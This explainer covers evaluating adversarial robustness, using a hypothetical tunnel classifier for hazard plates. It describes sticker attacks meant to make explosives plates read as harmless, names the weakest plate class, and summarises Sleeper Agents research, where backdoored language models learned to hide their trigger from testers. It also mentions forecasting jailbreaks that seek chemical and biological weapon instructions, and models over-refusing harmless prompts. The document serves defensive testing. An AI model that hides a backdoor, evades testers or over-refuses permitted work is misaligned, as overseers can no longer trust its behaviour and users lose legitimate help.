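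Adversarial training helped against unforeseen attacks, but the L∞-trained network's average accuracy against them was only about a quarter of its accuracy under small pixel changes. Its accuracy also varied widely between attacks, with 23.9% against wood-grain rings and 0.7% against coloured polygons. An attacker who can choose the effect would choose polygons, so the lowest result matters more for security than the average.

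Robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to unforeseen attacks are correlated across models, but measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, scored 19.2% against the unforeseen attacks, almost twice the L∞-trained ResNet-50's score, despite scoring 0.0% against small pixel changes.

Training against a stronger version of the known attack can reduce robustness to unforeseen ones. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored networks relative to others trained on the test attack itself. When they raised the L∞ training limit from 8 to 32 levels, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score against six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8.

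Variety in training seems to help more. On CIFAR10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined adversarial training with PixMix, a method that augments the training images. Average accuracy under the unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### Stickers on the plate

A physical attacker has less control than someone who edits pixels. A sticker has to work from several distances and angles and in changing light, and its colours have to survive printing, but it can completely replace whatever it covers. Tocchetti and colleagues mention that stickers on the road fooled Tesla's Autopilot. Kang and colleagues point out that researchers' physical attacks, such as patches on stop signs and altered spectacle frames, require someone to make an object and apply only to particular kinds of image. The tunnel's testers therefore can't download a standard test for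 hazard plates.

They write their own attack. For each of the 1,000 test images, a program searches for the colours and position of a sticker that covers at most 5% of the plate. It varies the angle and brightness during the search so that the sticker's effect does not depend on one exact view. A person then checks that the plate is still readable. The classifier gets 140 images right, a robust accuracy of 14%.

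If the attacker may use either stickers or small pixel changes, robust accuracy is at most 14%. That figure is also the more relevant one for this tunnel, where stickers are the more likely attack. But it comes from simulated stickers, which may work better than real ones, so the testers should print some of the successful designs, put them on a lorry and drive it past the camera.

### Fog, dirt and unfamiliar surroundings

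No attacker controls fog, so testers usually measure its effect as an average over random examples instead of searching for the worst case. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two kinds of test give different results. Models' performance on ImageNet-C, a collection of ordinary corruptions such as blur and fog, correlated with their performance on random versions of the new attacks. When the attacker optimised the settings, their performance looked more like it did under small pixel changes. Kang and colleagues found that light snowflakes with optimised settings exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

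Corruption tests show how a model handles unfamiliar conditions only if the corruptions were left out of its training. *Generalist++* (2025) tests adversarially trained models on CIFAR images with distortions left out of training, such as changed brightness and glass blur. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests more than 40 classifiers while gradually increasing the severity of effects such as snow, because one model may fail at every level and another only when snow hides much of the object. For the tunnel, a gradual test would show how thick the fog can get before the control system should send every lorry to an attendant.

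Accuracy can also drop when nothing is visibly wrong with the images. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a newly collected ImageNet test set on which many models lost roughly 11–14% of their accuracy, although their ranking stayed about the same. This is called distribution shift, which means that the cases a model handles differ from those in its training and test data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that real-world data contain several such shifts, which may go unnoticed. For example, the tunnel might get a new camera in the same month as the first winter fog and a new type of foreign plate.

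There is no agreed way to measure all this. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the paths of road users, calls current practice ad hoc. It splits existing data by a chosen characteristic, keeps one part out of training, and compares performance on the seen and unseen parts. The tunnel developers could do the same by leaving out all night-time images, or all plates from one country. They should also repeat the attacks on the unfamiliar images, because a smuggler can choose to attack in conditions missing from the training data, such as fog at night.

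### New attackers against hardened Go programs

All the tests so far use attacks designed in advance. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) instead trained new attackers against programs that already had a defence. They studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games by exploiting its poor judgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. The attacker was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

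Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The attackers could query the defended program's network as often as they liked but could not see its weights.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence, which starts a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The resulting program no longer lost to the original attacker. In the second defence, the researchers trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness.

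KataGo's strength depends on how many "visits" its search makes before each move. It plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Non-ring "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
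| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, the program needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture as it expects, because a rule against repeating positions forbids the move. Training this attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train the program. KataGo's developer added positions from the first two attacks in the table to the training data in February 2024, but the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to another variant.

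The nine-round defence shows how misleading a test with old attacks can be. At each round, the program quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games, and the final program also beat all the earlier ones. Yet the separately trained attacker won 81% of games with less than 5% of the program's training computation. The defence still made attacks harder, since the same attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched more deeply. The attack also took a lot of computation in absolute terms, with about 500 days on a single graphics processor needed just to win 60% of games at 256 visits.

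Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to handle once they know about it. The programs had apparently learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection might eventually protect a Go program fully. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine-round training.

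### How long it takes a person to find a failure

Human attackers can produce failures that no automatic search covers, but their results are hard to express as a robust accuracy. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) instead measured how long attackers took to find a failure. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, then a language model paraphrased those examples, and finally contractors wrote more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier.

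The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find an injury that the classifier missed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement. Among 100,033 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after. Robustness also transferred somewhat between attacks, since training on the handwritten and paraphrased examples already made the tool-assisted attack slower.

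However, the times depend on who is attacking and what counts as a success. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as text that only implied an injury. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, Redwood Research conceded that the tone of its original blog post had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples or eliminated the worst failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one team member had found a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

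Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more robust elsewhere. It did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, because the models were small and the team would have made several choices differently, such as retraining the classifier much more often and rewarding contractors for finding the most serious failures.

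Time to failure is still a useful result if testers also record the attackers' skills, tools and instructions, and how serious the failures were. At the tunnel, testers could give a few people tape, a printer and access to the classifier, and measure how long each person takes to make it misread a plate for explosives as one for something harmless.

### A coverage table

Testers can list what they have and have not tried in a table like the one below. The tunnel team has also measured the effects of larger pixel changes, small rotations and fog.

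| Condition | What to test | Tunnel classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attack type, within the limit | A full suite, including adaptive attacks | 49% at 8 levels |
| Same type, larger change | Rising limits until accuracy reaches zero | 33% at 12 levels, 0% at 20 |
| Different type of change | Rotations, shifts and unforeseen effects, alone and combined with pixel changes | 37% under small rotations and shifts; others not tested |
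| Physical change | Simulated attacks, then real objects in front of the real camera | 14% with simulated stickers; printed stickers not tested |
| Natural change | Weather, dirt, blur and new surroundings at rising severity | 88% in light fog and 61% in thick fog, with no attacker; others not tested |
| New attacker | People or programs that start afresh against the finished model | Not tested |

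Averaging the percentages would hide the weakest result, and the fog figures involve no attacker. The untested entries should stay in the table, since a reader might otherwise assume the 49% covers them.

If the developers train the classifier on stickers, the sticker test will no longer measure robustness to an attack left out of training. Kang and colleagues advise against training on the test attacks for this reason. The tunnel's testers should withhold at least one kind of physical change, such as strips of reflective tape, from the developers. They should also search for new stickers that fool the retrained model, because the Go programs beat their old attackers but then lost to new versions of the same trick.

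## What else does adversarial training change in a model?

Attack tests measure robustness to attack, which adversarial training is meant to improve. The training also changes how the model handles unaltered inputs, how evenly it performs across classes and how much it reveals about its training data. Attack tests miss most of these changes, so testers need to run further tests on both the finished model and the version from before adversarial training.

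### Lower accuracy on unaltered inputs

The tunnel classifier's clean accuracy fell from 97% to 93%, and losses like this are normal. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained CIFAR10 networks against PGD with different limits on how much each pixel value could change.

| Limit used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that limit | Ordinary network's robust accuracy at that limit |
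|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2 levels | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 levels | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 levels | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

When they left half of each training batch unaltered, clean accuracy at the 8-level limit rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

They also proved that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable on some tasks. Their proof uses an artificial task in which an attacker can reverse many weak features but can barely change one strong one. The strong feature matches the label in 95% of cases, and the weak features together match it almost always. Tramèr and Boneh later adapted this task.

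Suppose a classifier gets 99% of unaltered cases right. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier can afford errors in only 1%, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where they contradict the strong one. Now the attacker takes a case where all the features are right and reverses the weak ones. The classifier cannot distinguish this from an unaltered case where the strong feature is wrong, so it follows the weak features at least four times out of five and gets the label wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most one-fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then

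$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More training data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the task itself.

Researchers disagree about whether photographs create the same conflict. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". In the usual test collections, images of different classes are almost never close enough for a small alteration to turn one into the other, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this, but pointed out that ordinary networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and lose it when training stops them from using them. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes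 another widely accepted cause, that adversarial training tends to produce more complicated boundaries between classes, which work less well on unseen images. If that is the main cause, better training methods could recover much of the loss.

### Can developers avoid the loss?

TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, lets developers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. As *SORA* (2026) explains, it trains the model on unaltered images and adds a penalty if an attack changes the model's output:

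$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the set of class probabilities that the model gives for image *x*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the attack leaves those probabilities unchanged and grows as the attack shifts them further. A larger β puts more weight on resisting the attack.

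*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that raising β in TRADES from 1 to 6 on CIFAR10 increased robust accuracy from 42.3% to 50.7% but reduced clean accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%. TRADES therefore makes the trade-off adjustable but does not remove it. *FrameShield* (2025), on a system that detects unusual events in video, reports that TRADES gave slightly better clean accuracy than standard adversarial training but noticeably less robustness.

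More data can improve both figures. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists extra unlabelled images among the known remedies. Training methods have improved too. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that training on unaltered images and several attack strengths gave 94.19% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR10 images and 48.27% under changes of up to 8 levels. Doubling the weight on unaltered images raised the first figure to 94.56% but lowered the second to 46.63%, so some trade-off remained.

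In the largest comparison, *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 186 robust models from RobustBench and looked up the clean accuracy of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 levels and 8.5 points on ImageNet with a limit of 4. The average loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At best, a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points. These figures are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a similar network instead of an identical one.

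The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average for newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.54% to 91.00%.

Bunzel recommends always reporting the ordinary model's accuracy alongside the robust model's. Without the ordinary model's figure, a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy cannot know whether adversarial training lowered accuracy by two points or ten. The tunnel developers have both figures, but they should also compare the two models image by image. The net loss of 40 images could mean that the new model misreads 55 plates that the old one got right and correctly reads 15 that the old one got wrong.

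### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to robust overfitting, where robustness declines on unseen images while still improving on the training images. Gipiškis and colleagues note that this occurs across many datasets and training methods, particularly after developers reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step adjusts the weights. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline is more severe when the limit on changes to each pixel is 8 levels than when it is 2.

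One suspected cause is that the network memorises difficult training images instead of learning features that work on new ones. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robustness on unseen images was highest.

Recent sources differ on whether robust overfitting has been solved. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that it disappeared when the training attack maximised the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, instead of the usual loss. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping as only a partial remedy. Developers should therefore check for robust overfitting in every training run.

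The tunnel developers save the weights after each pass through the training images. They then run the training attack on 500 validation images, which they don't use for training or the final test.

| Passes through the training images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63% | 57% |
| 70 | 74% | 62% |
| 100 | 90% | 54% |

They keep the weights from pass 70, which later score 61% on the test set. A developer who tracked only results on the training images would have kept the weights from pass 100 and lost about eight points of robustness. The validation images must be separate from the test images, because using the test images to choose the best pass would make the final figure slightly too high.

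### Larger differences between classes

Average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on a particular class. Xu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10, which has the same number of images in every class, and compared their accuracy on each class. Under attack, the ordinary network got every image in four of the classes wrong.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
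|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

The classes that were already hardest lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues explain this with a task in which one class varies more than the other. In a one-dimensional version, the compact class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier chooses a boundary and assigns everything below it to the compact class.

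Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.34, which minimises the average error. If an attacker can move any case by 1 towards the other class, the two classes overlap more, and the boundary with the lowest average error under attack is at +0.24, further into the spread-out class.

| Boundary | Attack | Errors, compact class | Errors, spread-out class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (−0.34) | None | 4.9% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
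| Robust (+0.24) | None | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary (−0.34) | Shift of 1 | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Robust (+0.24) | Shift of 1 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

Moving the boundary lowers the average error under attack by about two percentage points. But the error on the spread-out class rises both with and without an attack, so the improvement comes entirely from the compact class.

*Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a more serious example, in which a network was trained to sort chest X-rays into four classes. After adversarial training, the number of test images it classified correctly fell from 800 to 717 out of 1,000, but the number of COVID-19 cases it recognised fell from 109 to 9 out of 176. It classified 116 of the 176 as normal. These figures come from one short training run with adversarial training and one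 without, so they don't show how often this happens. But a hospital that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) later confirmed this pattern in *GF-Score*, which examined 22 robust models using a score calculated from the models' confidence, without attacking them. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR10 models, and more robust models tended to have larger differences between classes. Shah et al. propose that a model should pass an audit only if its worst class reaches a set threshold.

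Developers can reduce the differences between classes. Xu and colleagues gave weak classes more weight in training and attacked their examples with larger changes. Robust accuracy rose from 17.3% to 30.5% for the worst class and from 43.6% to 47.3% on average. Average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) proposes another method aimed at the worst class, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) scores methods on average and worst-class robustness together.

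The tunnel's classifier is least robust on organic peroxides, whose half-red, half-yellow plate shares its colours with the plates for flammable liquids and oxidisers. It withstands the full attack suite on 16 of the 60 test images in this class (27%), compared with 49% overall. The 27% is a rough estimate because there are so few images, but a smuggler who learned of it would know which plate to tamper with. The testers should also break down the results by groups other than classes, such as night-time images and foreign plates.

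### More leakage about the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If the model was trained on a hospital's X-rays, the answer could reveal that a person was a patient there. Song, Shokri and Mittal reported in 2019 that adversarial training can make these attacks more successful. The training makes the model resist alterations of its training images, but the model often resists alterations less well for images it has never seen.

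A simple version of the attack uses that difference. The attacker runs PGD on an image and guesses that it was in the training set if the model still classifies it correctly. If half of the images really were in the training set, the share of correct guesses is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\text{robust accuracy on training images}-\text{robust accuracy on unseen images}}{2}$$

The tunnel classifier's robust accuracy under the training attack is 74% on training images and 61% on test images, so an attacker guessing whether an image was in the training set is right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the overfitted weights from pass 100, the figure would have been 68%. The classifier scores 95% on unaltered training images and 93% on unaltered test images, so testers who used only unaltered images would get 51% and might conclude that the model leaks almost nothing.

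However, a small gap does not rule out leakage. The Federal Office for Information Security describes research in which attackers identified training records that had an unusually strong influence on a model, even though the model worked well on new data. Testers should try stronger membership attacks and look for individual records that are easy to identify, especially if the training data are sensitive.

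### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data so that the finished model makes particular errors. The German study tested how poisoning interacts with adversarial training. Its researchers trained the X-ray network adversarially, then retrained it on data containing ten slightly altered images meant to make it classify healthy patients as COVID-19 cases.

After the poisoning attack, the adversarially trained network classified 222 of the 1,000 test images as COVID-19, up from 11. With the same settings, the attack raised the number from 142 to 188 for the network without adversarial training. The larger increase is only weak evidence that adversarial training made the network easier to poison, because the attack was unreliable and, with other settings, raised the ordinary network's number to 555. The researchers called the effect of adversarial training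 inconclusive.

They found a clearer effect in the opposite direction, as poisoning removed most of the robustness that adversarial training had provided. Before poisoning, the adversarially trained network kept more than 60% accuracy under every attack they tried. Afterwards, it was only slightly more robust than a poisoned network without adversarial training. The retraining itself may have caused some of this loss, but they did not test this by retraining a network on the same images without the poison. In either case, developers should repeat the attack tests after any retraining.

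More recent results are also mixed. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) finds, through mathematical analysis and experiments, that adversarial training reduces the effect of poisoned data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger) that worked just as well after adversarial training. Developers worried about poisoning can plant a known, harmless pattern in copies of their training data, train one model with adversarial training and one without, and compare how strongly each responds to the pattern.

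### Refusals and hidden failures in language models

For language models, the closest equivalent to lost clean accuracy is refusing harmless requests. A model that has learned to refuse any prompt with the wording or framing of an attack will also refuse harmless prompts that share it. Gipiškis and colleagues list this among the risks of excessive safety training.

A test of general knowledge may not detect the change, as Hu and colleagues' Llama results showed. Testers can instead use pairs of similar prompts, one harmless and one harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program and one about how to kill a person. They should report the refusal rate for both the harmless and the harmful prompts before and after training, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

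Adversarial training can also hide a failure without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a certain trigger. They found that adversarial training could teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

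### The tunnel classifier before and after

The table shows the side effects alongside the gain in robustness. The developers have not tested for poisoning, so they do not yet know whether adversarial training made the model easier or harder to poison.

| Property | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all classes | 1,000 unaltered test images | 97% | 93% |
| Clean accuracy, organic peroxides | 60 unaltered test images | 93% | 78% |
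| Robust accuracy, all classes | Full attack suite | 0% | 49% |
| Robust accuracy, organic peroxides | Full attack suite | 0% | 27% |
| Robust overfitting | Training attack on training images and on test images | 2% and 2% | 74% and 61% |
| Leakage about training data | Correct membership guesses, using the better of the clean and attacked results | 51% | 56.5% |
| Resistance to poisoning | Known pattern planted in copies of the training data | Not tested | Not tested |

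## How certain is a reported robustness figure?

The tunnel classifier withstood the full attack suite on 490 of 1,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 49%. A different sample of images would probably have given a slightly different result. The attacks may also have missed alterations that fool the classifier on some of the 490 images. Testing more images reduces the sampling error but doesn't make the attacks better at finding such alterations.

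### The margin of error from 1,000 images

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random draw from a much larger population. If a model gets a share $\bar{s}$ of *n* independent items right, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}},\qquad \bar{s}\pm1.96\times\mathrm{SE}$$

The tunnel's 49% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and an interval from about 46% to 52%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many images.

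| Tunnel result | Images correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 930 of 1,000 | 93% | 91–95% |
| Training attack | 610 of 1,000 | 61% | 58–64% |
| Full attack suite | 490 of 1,000 | 49% | 46–52% |
| Simulated stickers | 140 of 1,000 | 14% | 12–16% |
| Full attack suite, organic peroxides | 16 of 60 | 27% | 15–38% |

These intervals cover only sampling error. The full suite gave 49% on the same images, far outside the training attack's interval. Running the training attack on 100,000 images would have given a very narrow interval around roughly 61%, which would have been just as misleading.

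The upper end of the interval is more reliable than the lower end, because a better attack can only lower the figure. The classifier's true robust accuracy against changes of up to 8 levels is unlikely to be above 52%, but it could be well below 46%.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent. If the camera took five pictures of each of 200 lorries, one unusual plate could account for five failures. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of items *i* and *j* from the same group *c*:

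$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

If the five pictures of each lorry always passed or failed together, the 1,000 images would carry only as much information as 200, and the interval would widen to 42–56%. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that correcting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

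### When testers find no failures

The usual formula breaks down if a model passes every trial, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Testers can instead ask how high the failure rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit

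$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At a tunnel that handles 500 hazardous-goods lorries a day, that rate would mean a misread plate every two days. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the trials, so testing 3,000 plates photographed in clear weather sets no limit on the failure rate in fog or against a determined smuggler. The limit also holds only if testers recognise every failure. If the judge of a language model's answers misses half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

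### Repeated attempts

A failure rate of 0.1% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries succeeds at least once in 1,000 independent tries with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

Repeating a failed attack helps an attacker only if the attempts are at least partly independent. The tunnel classifier always gives the same answer to the same image file, so resubmitting a failed file gains nothing. A sticker on a real lorry gets a somewhat different result each time, because the light and the angle change. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth.

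Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance separately for each prompt. If prompt *i* produces the unwanted behaviour with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure when users send each of *n* prompts once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

An average attack success rate can hide a prompt that reliably works. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each work 0.1% of the time on one model, while on another model one prompt always works and the other 999 never do. The average is 0.1% for both models, but an attacker who finds the one working prompt can use it on the second model as often as they like.

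Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how effective the best prompt in a large deployment will be from the best prompts in a small test. They found that as the number of prompts *n* grows, the highest success probability *Q*(*n*) roughly follows

$$-\log_{10}Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to the ten most effective test prompts. For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works with probability 10⁻⁴ and the best of 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more steps of the same size give 2.25 and 1.69, so the best of 100,000 prompts should work about 2% of the time.

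Tests of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From up to 1,000 prompts, it forecast how effective the most effective of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They are useful for spotting a risk that a small test would miss, but too rough for a precise acceptance threshold. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it does not cover attackers who learn from their failures.

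### Comparing two models on the same images

Comparing the tunnel classifier before and after adversarial training image by image also reduces the margin of error. Some images are hard for both models, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. Miller's formula uses the variance of the differences between the two models' scores, each of which is −1, 0 or 1:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_{A,i}-s_{B,i})}{n}}$$

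In the earlier example, with 55 plates newly misread and 15 newly correct, the four-point loss in clean accuracy has a 95% interval of 2.4 to 5.6 points. Treating the two results as unrelated would give 2.1 to 5.9 points, which leads to the same conclusion here.

When the difference is smaller, pairing can determine whether there is good evidence of an improvement. For example, a second adversarially trained candidate might withstand the full suite on 515 images instead of 490, gaining 45 images and losing 20. The unpaired interval for this 2.5-point improvement runs from −1.9 to +6.9 points, so the improvement could be chance. The paired interval runs from +0.9 to +4.1 points, which is reasonable evidence that the second candidate is better against these attacks.

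Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons. If testers checked each of the tunnel classifier's 13 classes for a decline at the usual 5% level, and no class had really changed, they would have about a 49% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the checks were independent. The 27% for organic peroxides is probably slightly too low, because the testers singled it out as the worst of 13 noisy results. They should test that class again with new images.

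### Variation between training runs

A test result applies to one set of weights. Repeating the training with another random seed would produce a different model, even with the same data and settings. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, adversarially trained a CIFAR10 network with three seeds as part of the audit described below. Clean accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 81.3% and robust accuracy from 51.0% to 51.3%.

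That spread is smaller than the sampling error of about one point either way on CIFAR10's 10,000 test images. But three runs of a small network are weak evidence about other models, and results for a single class could vary more. Approving the tunnel classifier requires a test of the exact weights that will be deployed, while anyone claiming that a training method improves robustness should train several models with each method and report the spread.

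### A pass-or-fail test for the whole population

An approval decision often depends on whether the risk from an attack is below a set limit. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. It defines the risk as the share of all inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack but wrongly under one. The attacker may choose any combination of settings λ, such as the number and size of the steps, from a list, and *R*\* is the risk under the most damaging combination.

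The test starts from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, meaning that *R*\* is above a limit α. Testers may declare the model safe only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough, which gives the guarantee

$$P(\text{testers declare the model safe}\mid R^*>\alpha)\le\zeta$$

To apply the test, they run the attack with each combination of settings on *n* images that the developers did not use for training. For each combination they calculate a *p*-value, which is small if so few failures would be unlikely for a model with a true risk of α:

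$$p(\lambda)=\min\left\{e^{-n\,h(\hat{R}_\lambda,\alpha)},\;\; e\cdot P\left(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat{R}_\lambda\rceil\right)\right\}$$

Here $\hat{R}_\lambda$ is the share of images that the attack broke, Bin(*n*, α) is the number of failures among *n* independent trials that each fail with probability α, and

$$h(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Testers then take the largest *p*-value from all the combinations and declare the model safe only if that value is at most ζ. Because each combination requires a complete attack run, Feng and colleagues use an optimisation method that concentrates on promising combinations. They tighten the threshold to allow for the method's errors.

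In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, they set α to 10% and ζ to 5%. At those values, a model passes only if the most damaging settings break about 80 images or fewer. The full suite broke 440 of the tunnel images that the classifier had read correctly. If the suite counts as a single attack, the classifier fails, and the lowest whole-percentage limit it could pass is 48%.

PROSAC extends a result from the sample to the population, but only for the attack, type of change and size limit that the testers chose. If they chose a weak attack, a model with masked gradients could pass with a very low *p*-value. The guarantee limits the chance of passing an unsafe model, but a safe model may still fail, especially if testers use few images.

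### The canary audit

Robust accuracy is an average over ordinary test images, so it gives little information about the images that are easiest to attack. In their audit, Jung and Szyller look for a model's weakest behaviour by planting "canaries", which are training examples with deliberately wrong labels. The method comes from privacy research, where auditors plant records to find out how much a model reveals about its training data.

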